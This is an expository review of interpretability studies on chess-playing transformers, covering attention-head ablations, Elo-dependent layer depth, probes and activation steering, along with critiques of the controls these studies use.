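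Such comparisons matter because a head can stand out on one task without being specific to it. In Huang's work on GPT-2, five heads affected a word-copying task much more than randomly chosen heads did, even on new examples. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it weakened further in a larger sample.

### Empty threats and pointless moves

Litman next collected knight moves that attack something without creating a serious threat, for example because another piece protects the target, using 400 positions for each type of target. A positive number means the move's logit rises when head 5 is removed, so the head normally suppresses the move.

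| Target of the empty threat | Change after removing head 5 |
|---|---|
| pawn | −0.11 |
| bishop | −0.01 |
| rook | +0.13 |
| queen | +0.56 |

The head suppresses empty threats more strongly as the target's value rises. It has the opposite effect on real threats. In one position, a knight move to e5 attacks the queen and reaches a strong central square where no weaker piece can drive the knight away. Removing the head lowered this move's logit by 1.13. On a similar board where the knight forks the king and queen, the drop was 2.01.

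One possible explanation is that earlier layers raise the score of any attack on a valuable piece, and head 5 corrects this when the attack achieves nothing. Head 5 would then resemble the opposing components in Ahmad and colleagues' language models. An experimenter could test this by weakening the earlier signal and checking whether the suppression also shrinks.

The last set of tests sorted knight moves as good or bad and as attacking or quiet. A good move was the model's top choice, while a bad one ranked tenth or lower with a probability of at most 2 percent. An attacking move created a new threat against an undefended piece or one worth more than the knight, while a quiet move created no new attack. Litman excluded captures, promotions, checks and blunders.

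| | Quiet | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.30 ± 0.03 | −0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Bad | +0.78 ± 0.06 | +0.27 ± 0.07 |

The margins are standard errors. Litman calls moves that are both bad and quiet "pointless" and reports that the head suppresses them 2.93 times as strongly as bad attacking moves. Dividing 0.78 by 0.27 gives about 2.9, which confirms the order of the values in the bottom row. Read in the same order, the top row shows that the head supports good attacking moves more than good quiet ones, which agrees with the result for the knight on e5. On this basis, Litman renamed the head a "knight move auditor" that mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

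The new label fits the evidence much better than "fork detector", but the ratio is imprecise, since the standard errors allow anything from about 1.9 to 5.9. The table's evidence that the head affects only knight moves also comes mostly from pawn forks. Ordinary bishop, rook and queen moves would test this more directly.

A more serious problem is that the model's own scores determine which moves count as good or bad, and those scores include head 5's output. Suppose a move's logit is the sum of +1 or −1 from head 5 and +1 or −1 from the rest of the network, both at random. Every move that scores 2 then has +1 from the head, and every move that scores −2 has −1. Removing the head would lower the highest scores and raise the lowest, even though its output had nothing to do with chess. Some of the contrast between good and bad moves in the table could arise this way. Labels from Stockfish would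 avoid the problem. The empty threats are safer evidence because Litman selected them by what the knight attacks.

The emphasis on suppression also depends on comparing the head's output with zero. Most legal knight moves are probably neither strong nor threatening, so the head may lower the logit of a typical one. If the head's output were instead compared with its average, the head might appear to support bad attacking moves. Huang raises a related concern, that a network never encounters an output of exactly zero in training. The differences between cells don't depend on the baseline. Among good moves, attacking moves get 0.37 more from the head than quiet ones, and among bad moves they get 0.51 more.

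The tests also leave out checks, although a check accounted for most of the jump in the edited boards. In the last table, even good attacking moves lose only 0.67 without the head, compared with 2.78 for forks. The gap could come from the check, the attack on the queen, or the combination. Removing head 5 on the four kinds of edited board, which Litman already had, would distinguish these explanations.

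The filters are also inconsistent. One test counts a knight attack on a protected queen as an empty threat, while the other counts it as a real one because the queen is worth more than the knight. Litman wrote the filters by hand and revised them after noticing exceptions such as discovered checks, so every average depends on these choices. The forks also came from games in which a player had found them, so the sample may leave out harder ones.

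### A matching shape is not a mechanism

The knight-shaped bias could explain why head 5 affects knight moves and not pawn forks. A pawn attacks diagonally, so a head that follows knight moves would not usually link the pawn's landing square to its targets. But Litman warns that the shape may have no causal role. Another head has a bias that looks like a bishop's moves, yet it is unrelated to where the logits of bishop moves rise.

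Removing the whole head can't settle this, because it removes the bias, the dot product and the information the head moves. A better test would keep the head but set its bias to zero, or replace the bias with a rook-shaped one. If the fork's logit barely changed, the dot product alone would be enough to direct the attention. If the fork lost most of the 2.78, the attention would depend on the bias's knight shape. Litman says the bias and the dot product have not yet been tested separately.

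### Deeper heads at higher Elo

The posts on head 5 used only high Elo settings. In September 2026, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, also by Litman, examined Elo settings from 700 to 2500. It uses the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which has 16 heads per layer rather than eight. Monroe and colleagues fix the size of a head at 32 numbers, so the number of heads grows with the length of the token vectors.

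| Version | Numbers per token | Heads per layer | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million parameters | 256 | 8 | 64 |
| 23 million | 512 | 16 | 128 |
| 79 million | 1024 | 32 | 256 |

*Chessformer lens app demo* also counts 128 heads in the middle version. In its example, the model no longer chooses a queen sacrifice from a famous Paul Morphy game once one of these heads is removed. The head counts in the posts and the paper are therefore consistent, but head 5 of layer 5 in the small model may not do the same job as head 5 of layer 5 in the larger one.

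Maia-3 represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

eₖ = (1 − k/5000) · e_weak + (k/5000) · e_strong

At a skill setting of 700, the mixture is 86 percent weak and 14 percent strong, and at 2500 it is half of each. Litman could therefore change the skill setting without changing the board or any weight.

To measure depth, Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn and recorded the absolute change in the move's logit. If mₗ is the sum of these changes in layer l, the causal centre of mass is

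C = Σ l · mₗ / Σ mₗ

In a small example, only three heads matter, in layers 2, 5 and 7:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low Elo | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.00 |
| high Elo, deep heads grow | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.83 |
| high Elo, shallow head fades | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.82 |

For the low Elo, the centre is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 3. The other two rows have almost the same centre for opposite reasons, so readers also need the sizes of the individual effects to interpret the measure.

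Between Elo 700 and 2500, the centre moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, compared with 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.52 for pawn and rook forks. These figures use only positions where the fork was the model's top move at every Elo. The centre deepened with every 100-point increase for all four pieces. More than half of the knight's shift occurred by Elo 1100, although equal rating steps change the input vector by equal amounts.

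The results of removing individual heads suggest that the real network is closer to the middle row of the example. Removing head 8 in layer 2 lowers a fork's logit by roughly 0.5 to 0.75 at every Elo. The effects of removing head 2 in layer 5 and head 12 in layer 7 grow four- to eightfold as Elo rises, and at 2500 these two heads account for 30 percent of the total effect for knight forks.

### Which part of the fork moves deeper

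Litman again edited the boards to remove one target at a time. When he moved a king or queen, the new position had to be legal and the opponent had to be unable to capture the forking piece. Another edit left a fork of two pieces other than the king and queen. The table shows the deepening, in layers, from Elo 700 to 2500.

| Forking piece | Fork | Check only | Queen attack only | Two other pieces |
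|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| bishop | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| rook | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Removing either target cut the knight's shift by more than half. Since the knight makes the same move each time, the extra depth depends on what it attacks, not just on a knight moving. For pawns, the shift for a fork was indistinguishable from that for a check alone.

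The knight fork's 0.86 also exceeds the sum of its parts, 0.40 and 0.34. According to the paper, this is consistent with a fork representation that contains more than those parts. But the centre of mass is a ratio, so its shifts need not add up even when the logits do. The interaction measured in the small model, which was near zero, is a more direct test of additivity, and no comparable measurement exists yet for the larger model.

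The centres of all the other moves Litman measured, including quiet moves and blunders, also shifted to deeper layers as Elo rose. The blunders help rule out growing confidence as the cause, because the knight blunder the model rated most probable lost more than half of its probability as Elo rose, yet its centre moved 0.32 layers deeper.

The length of the calculation doesn't explain the differences between moves either. In Lichess puzzles, Litman compared the deepening of each solution with that of the best alternative move. The solution's excess was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. Knight forks of king and queen had an excess of 0.51 layers, while sacrifices had almost none.

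Despite these comparisons, compensation by later layers could still bias the measure. Later layers can make up for the loss of an early head, but little remains after layer 7 to make up for a head lost there. If compensation became stronger at higher Elo, early heads would appear less important and the centre would move deeper, even if the heads did the same work. This is less likely given a check that Litman made without removing any heads. The point at which a fork's logit reached 75 percent of its final value also moved deeper as Elo rose, with only small reversals. This relative threshold is also fairer to weak moves than the fixed threshold of 2.5 in the earlier posts.

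In the first post on knight forks, Litman had predicted the opposite shift, with tactical representations appearing in earlier layers as the skill setting rose. That was reasonable, because a network that detects a fork early has more layers left in which to use it. The paper compares its result with a finding that human experts plan further ahead than weaker players. The comparison is loose, because a layer of computation does not correspond to a move of planning, and the shift was no larger for mate puzzles with longer solutions.

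Jiao and colleagues found almost constant probe accuracy across skill settings in Maia-2, so deeper computation also need not mean that the network encodes more chess concepts. Litman suggests that the model instead keeps using a simple calculation in layer 2 and adds more specialised heads at higher Elo. The evidence for what those heads do comes mainly from their attention maps. The attention of head 2 in layer 5 follows knight moves and seems to link valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. Litman had warned about this kind of visual match, and no one has yet measured the head's effect on pointless knight moves.

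## Whether an encoded concept affects the move chosen

A probe may be able to tell from a network's activations that a knight is pinned even if the network doesn't use that information. If shifting the activations toward "pinned" changes the network's output, the network probably uses the information for something, but the change may be too small, or too similar across moves, to alter which move ranks first. The strongest evidence would be a shift that changes the top-ranked move to one that makes sense with the pin added or removed.

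After Karvonen edited Chess-GPT to erase a pawn from its internal board, most of its moves were legal on a board without that pawn, which is evidence that the encoded location of a piece affects the move chosen. This is harder to show for tactical and strategic ideas. Probes for ideas such as knight outposts in DeepMind's 270-million-parameter model tested only whether the ideas can be decoded, and *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* found that a supposed fork detector in Maia-3 affects many kinds of knight move. Two studies from 2026 go further, one on pins in the DeepMind model and one on Maia-2's blunders at low Elo settings.

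### A direction for pins

The probe for absolute pins in *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* scores well above all its baselines, of which the raw board is the most informative. Whether a rook on e1 pins a knight on e5 to a king on e8 depends on all three pieces and on the squares between them being empty, and a weighted sum of the board's contents can't capture that combination. The trained network must therefore have computed part of the answer.

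To see whether the pin information affects the output, the researchers shifted activations along a *mean-difference* direction. The usual recipe averages the activations x⁺ of n positions with the concept, averages the activations x⁻ of m positions without it, and subtracts:

d = (1/n) Σ x⁺ − (1/m) Σ x⁻

x′ = x + α · d / ‖d‖

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, and α sets the size of the shift. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and two positions with a pin give (4, 1) and (6, 3), while two without give (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), so d is (3, 0). A shift with α = 3 moves the average activation without a pin to the average with one, and α = −3 does the reverse.

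Shifting the DeepMind model's activations in this way changed its predicted winning chances. Whether this change is evidence about pins depends on what the researchers compare it with.

### Why a random direction is too easy to beat

The usual control is a push of the same size in a random direction. In a space of 1,024 numbers, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a cosine typically about 1/√1024, or 0.03. Suppose the model's evaluation depends equally on only 20 perpendicular directions in that space. A random push of length 10 then has a component of about 10 × √(20/1024) = 1.4 within those 20 dimensions. A push of the same length along any one of the 20 has the full 10, whether that direction represents a pin, a passed pawn or the number of queens. If a push along the pin direction has a larger effect than a random one, that rules out the size of the push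 as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to pins.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of control matters in a language model, Qwen3-14B. They built a mean-difference direction from 128 pairs of examples, intended to make the model less inclined to agree with users who are factually wrong. They compared its effect, 4.23 on their scale, with the effects of 320 directions from each of three sources. They scaled every direction so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount.

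| Source of the comparison directions | Effect that 5% of them exceed | Directions that beat 4.23 | Typical size of the cosine with the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| random mix of the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| same recipe, with the two examples swapped in random pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The tested direction beats the random directions easily, but the other two kinds of control only narrowly. But the strictest control is flawed, because swapping the examples in some pairs often leaves much of the original direction in place. All four directions that beat the tested one had a cosine similarity with it above 0.80, so they were largely the same direction.

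Another option is to use the difference between the activations from two randomly paired inputs. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses such differences as a control that matches concept directions in everything except meaning. The activation under test should not be one of the pair. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that if it were, the difference would include the negative of the original activation, so adding the difference would partly shrink that activation.

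The pin study's control is a "placebo" direction that represents a different chess concept, the geometric alignment of a king and a sliding piece (a rook, bishop or queen). Such an alignment is necessary for an absolute pin but not sufficient. For example, with a second black piece on e7, the rook on e1 and the king on e8 are still on the same file, but the knight on e5 can move freely.

At the same magnitude, the placebo direction (alignment) changed the model's output more than the pin direction did. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the pin direction does not simply duplicate the alignment direction. A random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to the pin direction, but the placebo, unlike a random direction, corresponds to something the network may well compute.

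That last point also limits what the placebo can show. A medical placebo is inert, but a rook on the king's file matters in chess even when two pieces stand between it and the king, because if one of them moves, the other is pinned. Responding to alignment may therefore be useful for the DeepMind model's move predictions. The placebo's larger effect means that the size of the pin effect is no evidence for a specific response to pins, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores them.

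Confirming a specific prediction would be better evidence than finding a larger effect. When Davis and colleagues edited a network's stored board, the network put most of its probability on moves that were legal on the edited board, a result few wrong directions would produce. A change in the winning chances is much less specific, and many directions can produce it.

### A different value but the same move

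Each of the DeepMind model's 128 ranges of winning chances, or buckets, is about 0.78 percentage points wide. As Ruoss and colleagues describe, the estimated value of a move a in position s is the average over these buckets,

Q(s, a) = Σ pᵢ zᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of bucket i and zᵢ is its value. The model recommends the legal move with the highest Q.

Counting bucket flips, cases where the most likely bucket changes, is a natural but very sensitive way to measure the effect of patching. If two neighbouring buckets have probabilities of 31 and 30 percent, moving one percentage point from the first to the second reverses their order but changes the estimated value by less than 0.01 percentage points. Such near-ties should be common because Ruoss and colleagues spread each training label over neighbouring buckets.

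Larger shifts can leave the recommendation unchanged too. Suppose patching lowers the estimate for each of three moves by 2 points:

| Move | Estimate before | Bucket | Estimate after | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.0% | 80 | 60.0% | 77 |
| B | 58.5% | 75 | 56.5% | 73 |
| C | 41.0% | 53 | 39.0% | 50 |

Every bucket changes, but A is still the best move. For B to overtake A, the patch would have to lower A's estimate by at least 3.5 points more than B's. When individual moves were scored in the pin study, the recommended move rarely changed, although buckets flipped much more often. So the pin direction mostly raises or lowers the model's evaluation of positions without changing the move it chooses.

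How strongly this counts against the encoded pin affecting the move chosen depends on how often a pin *should* change the move. When the pinned piece belongs to the side to move, the rules already forbid most of the moves that the pin should discourage. For example, with Black to play, a knight on e5 pinned to its king by a rook on e1 has no legal moves, so the model doesn't have to score any. The pin can affect only how the model scores Black's other moves.

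A pin is more likely to decide the move when the pinned piece belongs to the opponent and is guarding something. Suppose White has a king on a1, a queen on g2 and a rook on e1, while Black has a king on e8, a knight on e5, a bishop on g4 and a pawn on d6. White's queen can take the bishop without being recaptured, since only the pinned knight guards it and that knight can't move. If Black's king is on f8 instead, there is no pin, and the knight can take the queen.

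Subtracting the pin direction on the first board should therefore lower the value of the queen capture far more than that of a quiet king move. Moving the king to f8 on the actual board would show how large the effect should be. An experimenter could use many such pairs of boards to count how often the recommended move changes when the pin is removed from the board, and how often it changes when the pin direction is subtracted instead. If the first figure were 60 percent and the second 3 percent, the direction would evidently not carry the information the model uses. If both were about 3 percent, subtracting the direction would change the move about as rarely as expected.

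### Where a concept is readable and where it matters

In both the 270M model and a 9M version, patching has its largest effect at a different layer from the one where the pin probe is most accurate. Patching only at the probe's best layer would therefore misrepresent the pin's influence.

The architecture helps explain why patching a pin that a probe can read may not change the model's output. After a patch in an early layer, later layers may work out the pin again from the pieces, which the patch left unchanged. The model computes its evaluation from the final token, so after the last attention step, nothing in another token can affect the evaluation, even if a probe can clearly read a pin there.

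In language models too, a probe can detect a concept accurately without providing a good direction for controlling behaviour. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-70B call external tools less often. A linear probe separated two kinds of heading perfectly, but steering with its direction left an average of 1.235 tool calls, compared with 0.235 for the mean-difference direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that this happens because probes also rely on directions that predict the concept but hardly influence later computation. Restricting probes to influential directions improved steering substantially and lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

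A probe that beats its baselines may also be too weak to steer with. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares directions in three language models. Directions with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, even though the one that scored 0.632 had clearly beaten its random baseline. A direction with a score of 0.778 had a modest effect. Three models can't establish a threshold, but the result is a reason not to treat an above-baseline score as a sign that a network relies on a concept.

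### The same concepts at every Elo setting

Maia-2 allows a different kind of test because its Elo setting changes its moves while the board and the network's weights stay the same. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao and colleagues asked whether the model blunders at low Elo settings because it no longer encodes the relevant chess concepts or because it uses them differently.

The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions that had Stockfish evaluations, using all 11 of its rating settings, from below 1100 to at least 2000, and always giving both players the same rating. They kept a position if the model chose a worse move at low settings, then switched to Stockfish's best move and chose it at every higher setting. The move at the lowest setting also had to be a blunder, defined as a move that loses more than 10 percentage points of winning chances. This left 1,147,280 positions.

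The 172 concepts are rules that a program can check on the current board. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as "the opponent has a piece on d5 with more attackers than defenders". Another 17 are forks and pins, and 23 describe features such as connected rooks or open files. The remaining four concern safety, namely whether each side's king is in danger and whether each side can capture the enemy queen.

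For every concept and setting, the researchers trained linear probes after each of Maia-2's two transformer blocks. They used up to 5,000 positions with the concept and an equal number without it, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Average accuracy on new positions was 96.0 percent after the first block and 95.9 percent after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across settings was only 0.57 percentage points. Accuracy varied just as little for king and queen safety as for the other concepts.

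Even so, each setting might store the concepts in its own format, and training separate probes for each setting would not reveal this. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested each probe at the other settings without retraining it. Accuracy fell by less than half a point on average. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest, so the settings share most of the format.

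### What the probes had to read

An accuracy of 96 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because every label can be worked out from the board position in the input. Jiao and colleagues report no control probes on the raw board, on an untrained network or with shuffled labels. For many of the square concepts, a probe could score well using only the contents of one square. Suppose it outputs "yes" whenever an enemy piece stands on d5, and such a piece is there in every position with the concept and 20 percent of those without it. If the two groups are the same size, the probe is 90 percent accurate without using any information about attackers or defenders. Restricting the test to positions with an enemy piece on d5 would remove this shortcut.

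The architecture also favours flat curves. The Elo setting first has an effect in the attention queries of the two transformer blocks, after the convolutions have processed the board. The residual stream can carry the convolutions' output past both blocks unchanged at every setting. Training further encourages the network to keep this information, because Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 to identify the legal moves. These moves are the same for a beginner and a master, and they determine whether a player "can capture the enemy queen".

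These objections do little to weaken the narrower conclusion that the concepts remain available at low Elo settings. Jiao and colleagues chose rules that don't use search so that the correct labels would not vary with the Elo setting, and they state that their concepts don't cover planning several moves ahead. But the paper uses the term "knowledge", which is a stronger claim than availability. A network that only kept a clear copy of the board would score well on many of these probes.

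The Elo setting does change what a linear probe can recover, at least for judgements that depend on more than a simple rule. In the paper introducing Maia-2, Tang and colleagues found that probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation better as the Elo setting rose, while the results for capturing the queen and for owning two bishops stayed about the same. The evaluation was also easier to recover before the two transformer blocks than after them, which they think may be an adjustment for human imperfection.

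None of this shows what a piece token encodes, because Maia-2's tokens don't represent squares and the probes received only the average of the tokens. A successful probe for king danger shows that the averaged vector contains information about the squares around the king, but not which tokens it came from.

### Recovering the best move at low settings

Jiao and colleagues then tried to recover the better moves from the activations at low Elo settings. In one experiment, they retrained only the policy head, the final linear layer that turns a vector of 1,024 numbers into move scores and holds 8.2 percent of the model's parameters. They trained a separate head for each of 71 concepts to predict the best move at every Elo setting. For each concept, they used positions where the best move deals with it, for example by capturing an under-defended piece or by moving or defending a threatened one.

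The other experiment left all the weights unchanged and amplified sparse autoencoder features associated with the concept. The table shows how often each version of the model chose the best move on positions held out from training.

| Elo setting | Original model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Retrained policy head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
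| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The starting point is low because the dataset includes only positions that the original model gets wrong at its lowest setting. The 14.4 percent is the average of zero at that setting and about 29 percent at the next.

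Jiao and colleagues argue that the retrained heads use information already in the activations, rather than having learned to play better chess, because a linear layer can only reweight the numbers it receives. They also ran two tests. When they applied each head to positions for *other* concepts, it did worse than the original model at all but the lowest settings, so the heads had not improved at chess in general. When they trained the heads only on activations from the highest setting, accuracy below 1200 still reached 80.0 percent, so training on low-setting activations was not necessary.

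These replies address a general improvement but not a narrower shortcut. For example, if the concept is an under-defended enemy piece on d5, and the best move in the training positions is usually to capture it, a head can improve by adding a bonus to every move to d5, regardless of the rest of the board. If a blunder elsewhere has a logit of 3 and the capture has 2, a bonus of 2 puts the capture ahead. It will do the same in the test positions, because they passed the same filter. The bonus would do harm on positions for other concepts, which matches what the cross-test found.

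The high-setting experiment also fits this reading. The original head already picks the best move in all of those training examples, so further training can only strengthen its tendency to pick such moves. A head with a stronger tendency to pick captures on d5 would also pick them at low settings.

As a simple control, an experimenter could retrain only the constants that the policy head adds to each move's score. These constants are the same in every position, so whatever retraining them recovers can't come from concepts in the activations. Retraining them should work best for concepts tied to one square and worst for those that can occur anywhere, such as knight forks, so reporting the two groups separately would also help.

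Even without any shortcut, retraining the head is closer to probing than to patching. A new decoder, trained with best moves as labels, shows that the activations contain enough information to choose those moves. This is useful evidence about what the network *could* do at a low Elo setting, but it does not show which part of the original computation leads to the blunder. Jiao and colleagues say explicitly that the cause need not lie in the policy head.

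### Amplifying a concept's features

Feature steering comes closer to testing the model's own computation, because the original policy head still chooses the move. Jiao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the output of the second block's feed-forward layer, averaged over the eight tokens. For each concept they ranked the features by how well their activity separated positions with and without it. They then multiplied the activations of the top features (between 1 and 20 of them) by a factor α between 2 and 20:

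h′ⱼ = α · hⱼ

and put the reconstructed output back into the network. They chose the number of features and the factor separately for each concept and Elo setting, picking whatever gave the most best moves on the training positions.

Below 1200, steering raised accuracy from 14.4 to 42.7 percent. At the settings where the original model had not yet switched to the best move, it also cut the share of moves that ignored the concept from 93.7 to 48.6 percent. Probes trained before the steering were on average 0.86 percentage points more accurate after it. Steering therefore changed the moves substantially but barely changed how well the probes could read the concepts, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that a model can encode a concept without using it to choose a move.

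The random features are a weak control, and not only for the reason that random directions are. Most randomly chosen features in a sparse dictionary are inactive in any given position, and multiplying an inactive feature by 20 leaves it at zero. Amplifying them may therefore do almost nothing, and the result of 16.3 percent is hardly distinguishable from no steering. A fairer comparison would amplify features for a different concept that are active in the same position, as the pin study compared pins with alignment. If amplifying features for an open file improved a move that should rescue a knight, the gain would not be specific to the threat.

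After the second feed-forward layer, the network only averages and normalises the tokens before the policy head scores the moves. Steering there shows that strengthening the features makes the original head favour better moves, but it can't show that earlier layers used the concept to work out a move.

The choice of positions and steering strength may help explain why a concept's features often changed Maia-2's move, while a concept's direction rarely changed the DeepMind model's. The Maia-2 experiments used only positions where a different Elo setting is already enough to switch the model to the best move. Tang and colleagues found that only about 22 percent of positions meet this condition, and requiring a blunder at the lowest setting removed half of the candidates that Jiao and colleagues had found. Because the model's choice is easy to change in these positions, moderate steering will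 change more moves there than it would elsewhere. The steering strength was also tuned to produce the best move, so the 42.7 percent is weak evidence of how often these concepts decide Maia-2's moves in ordinary games.

Steering in the opposite direction would make the case for Maia-2 much stronger. At the highest setting, the model plays the best move in all of these positions. If it does so because it uses its encoding of the threat, shrinking the threat's features at that setting should bring back the blunder, and shrinking equally active features for an unrelated concept should not.
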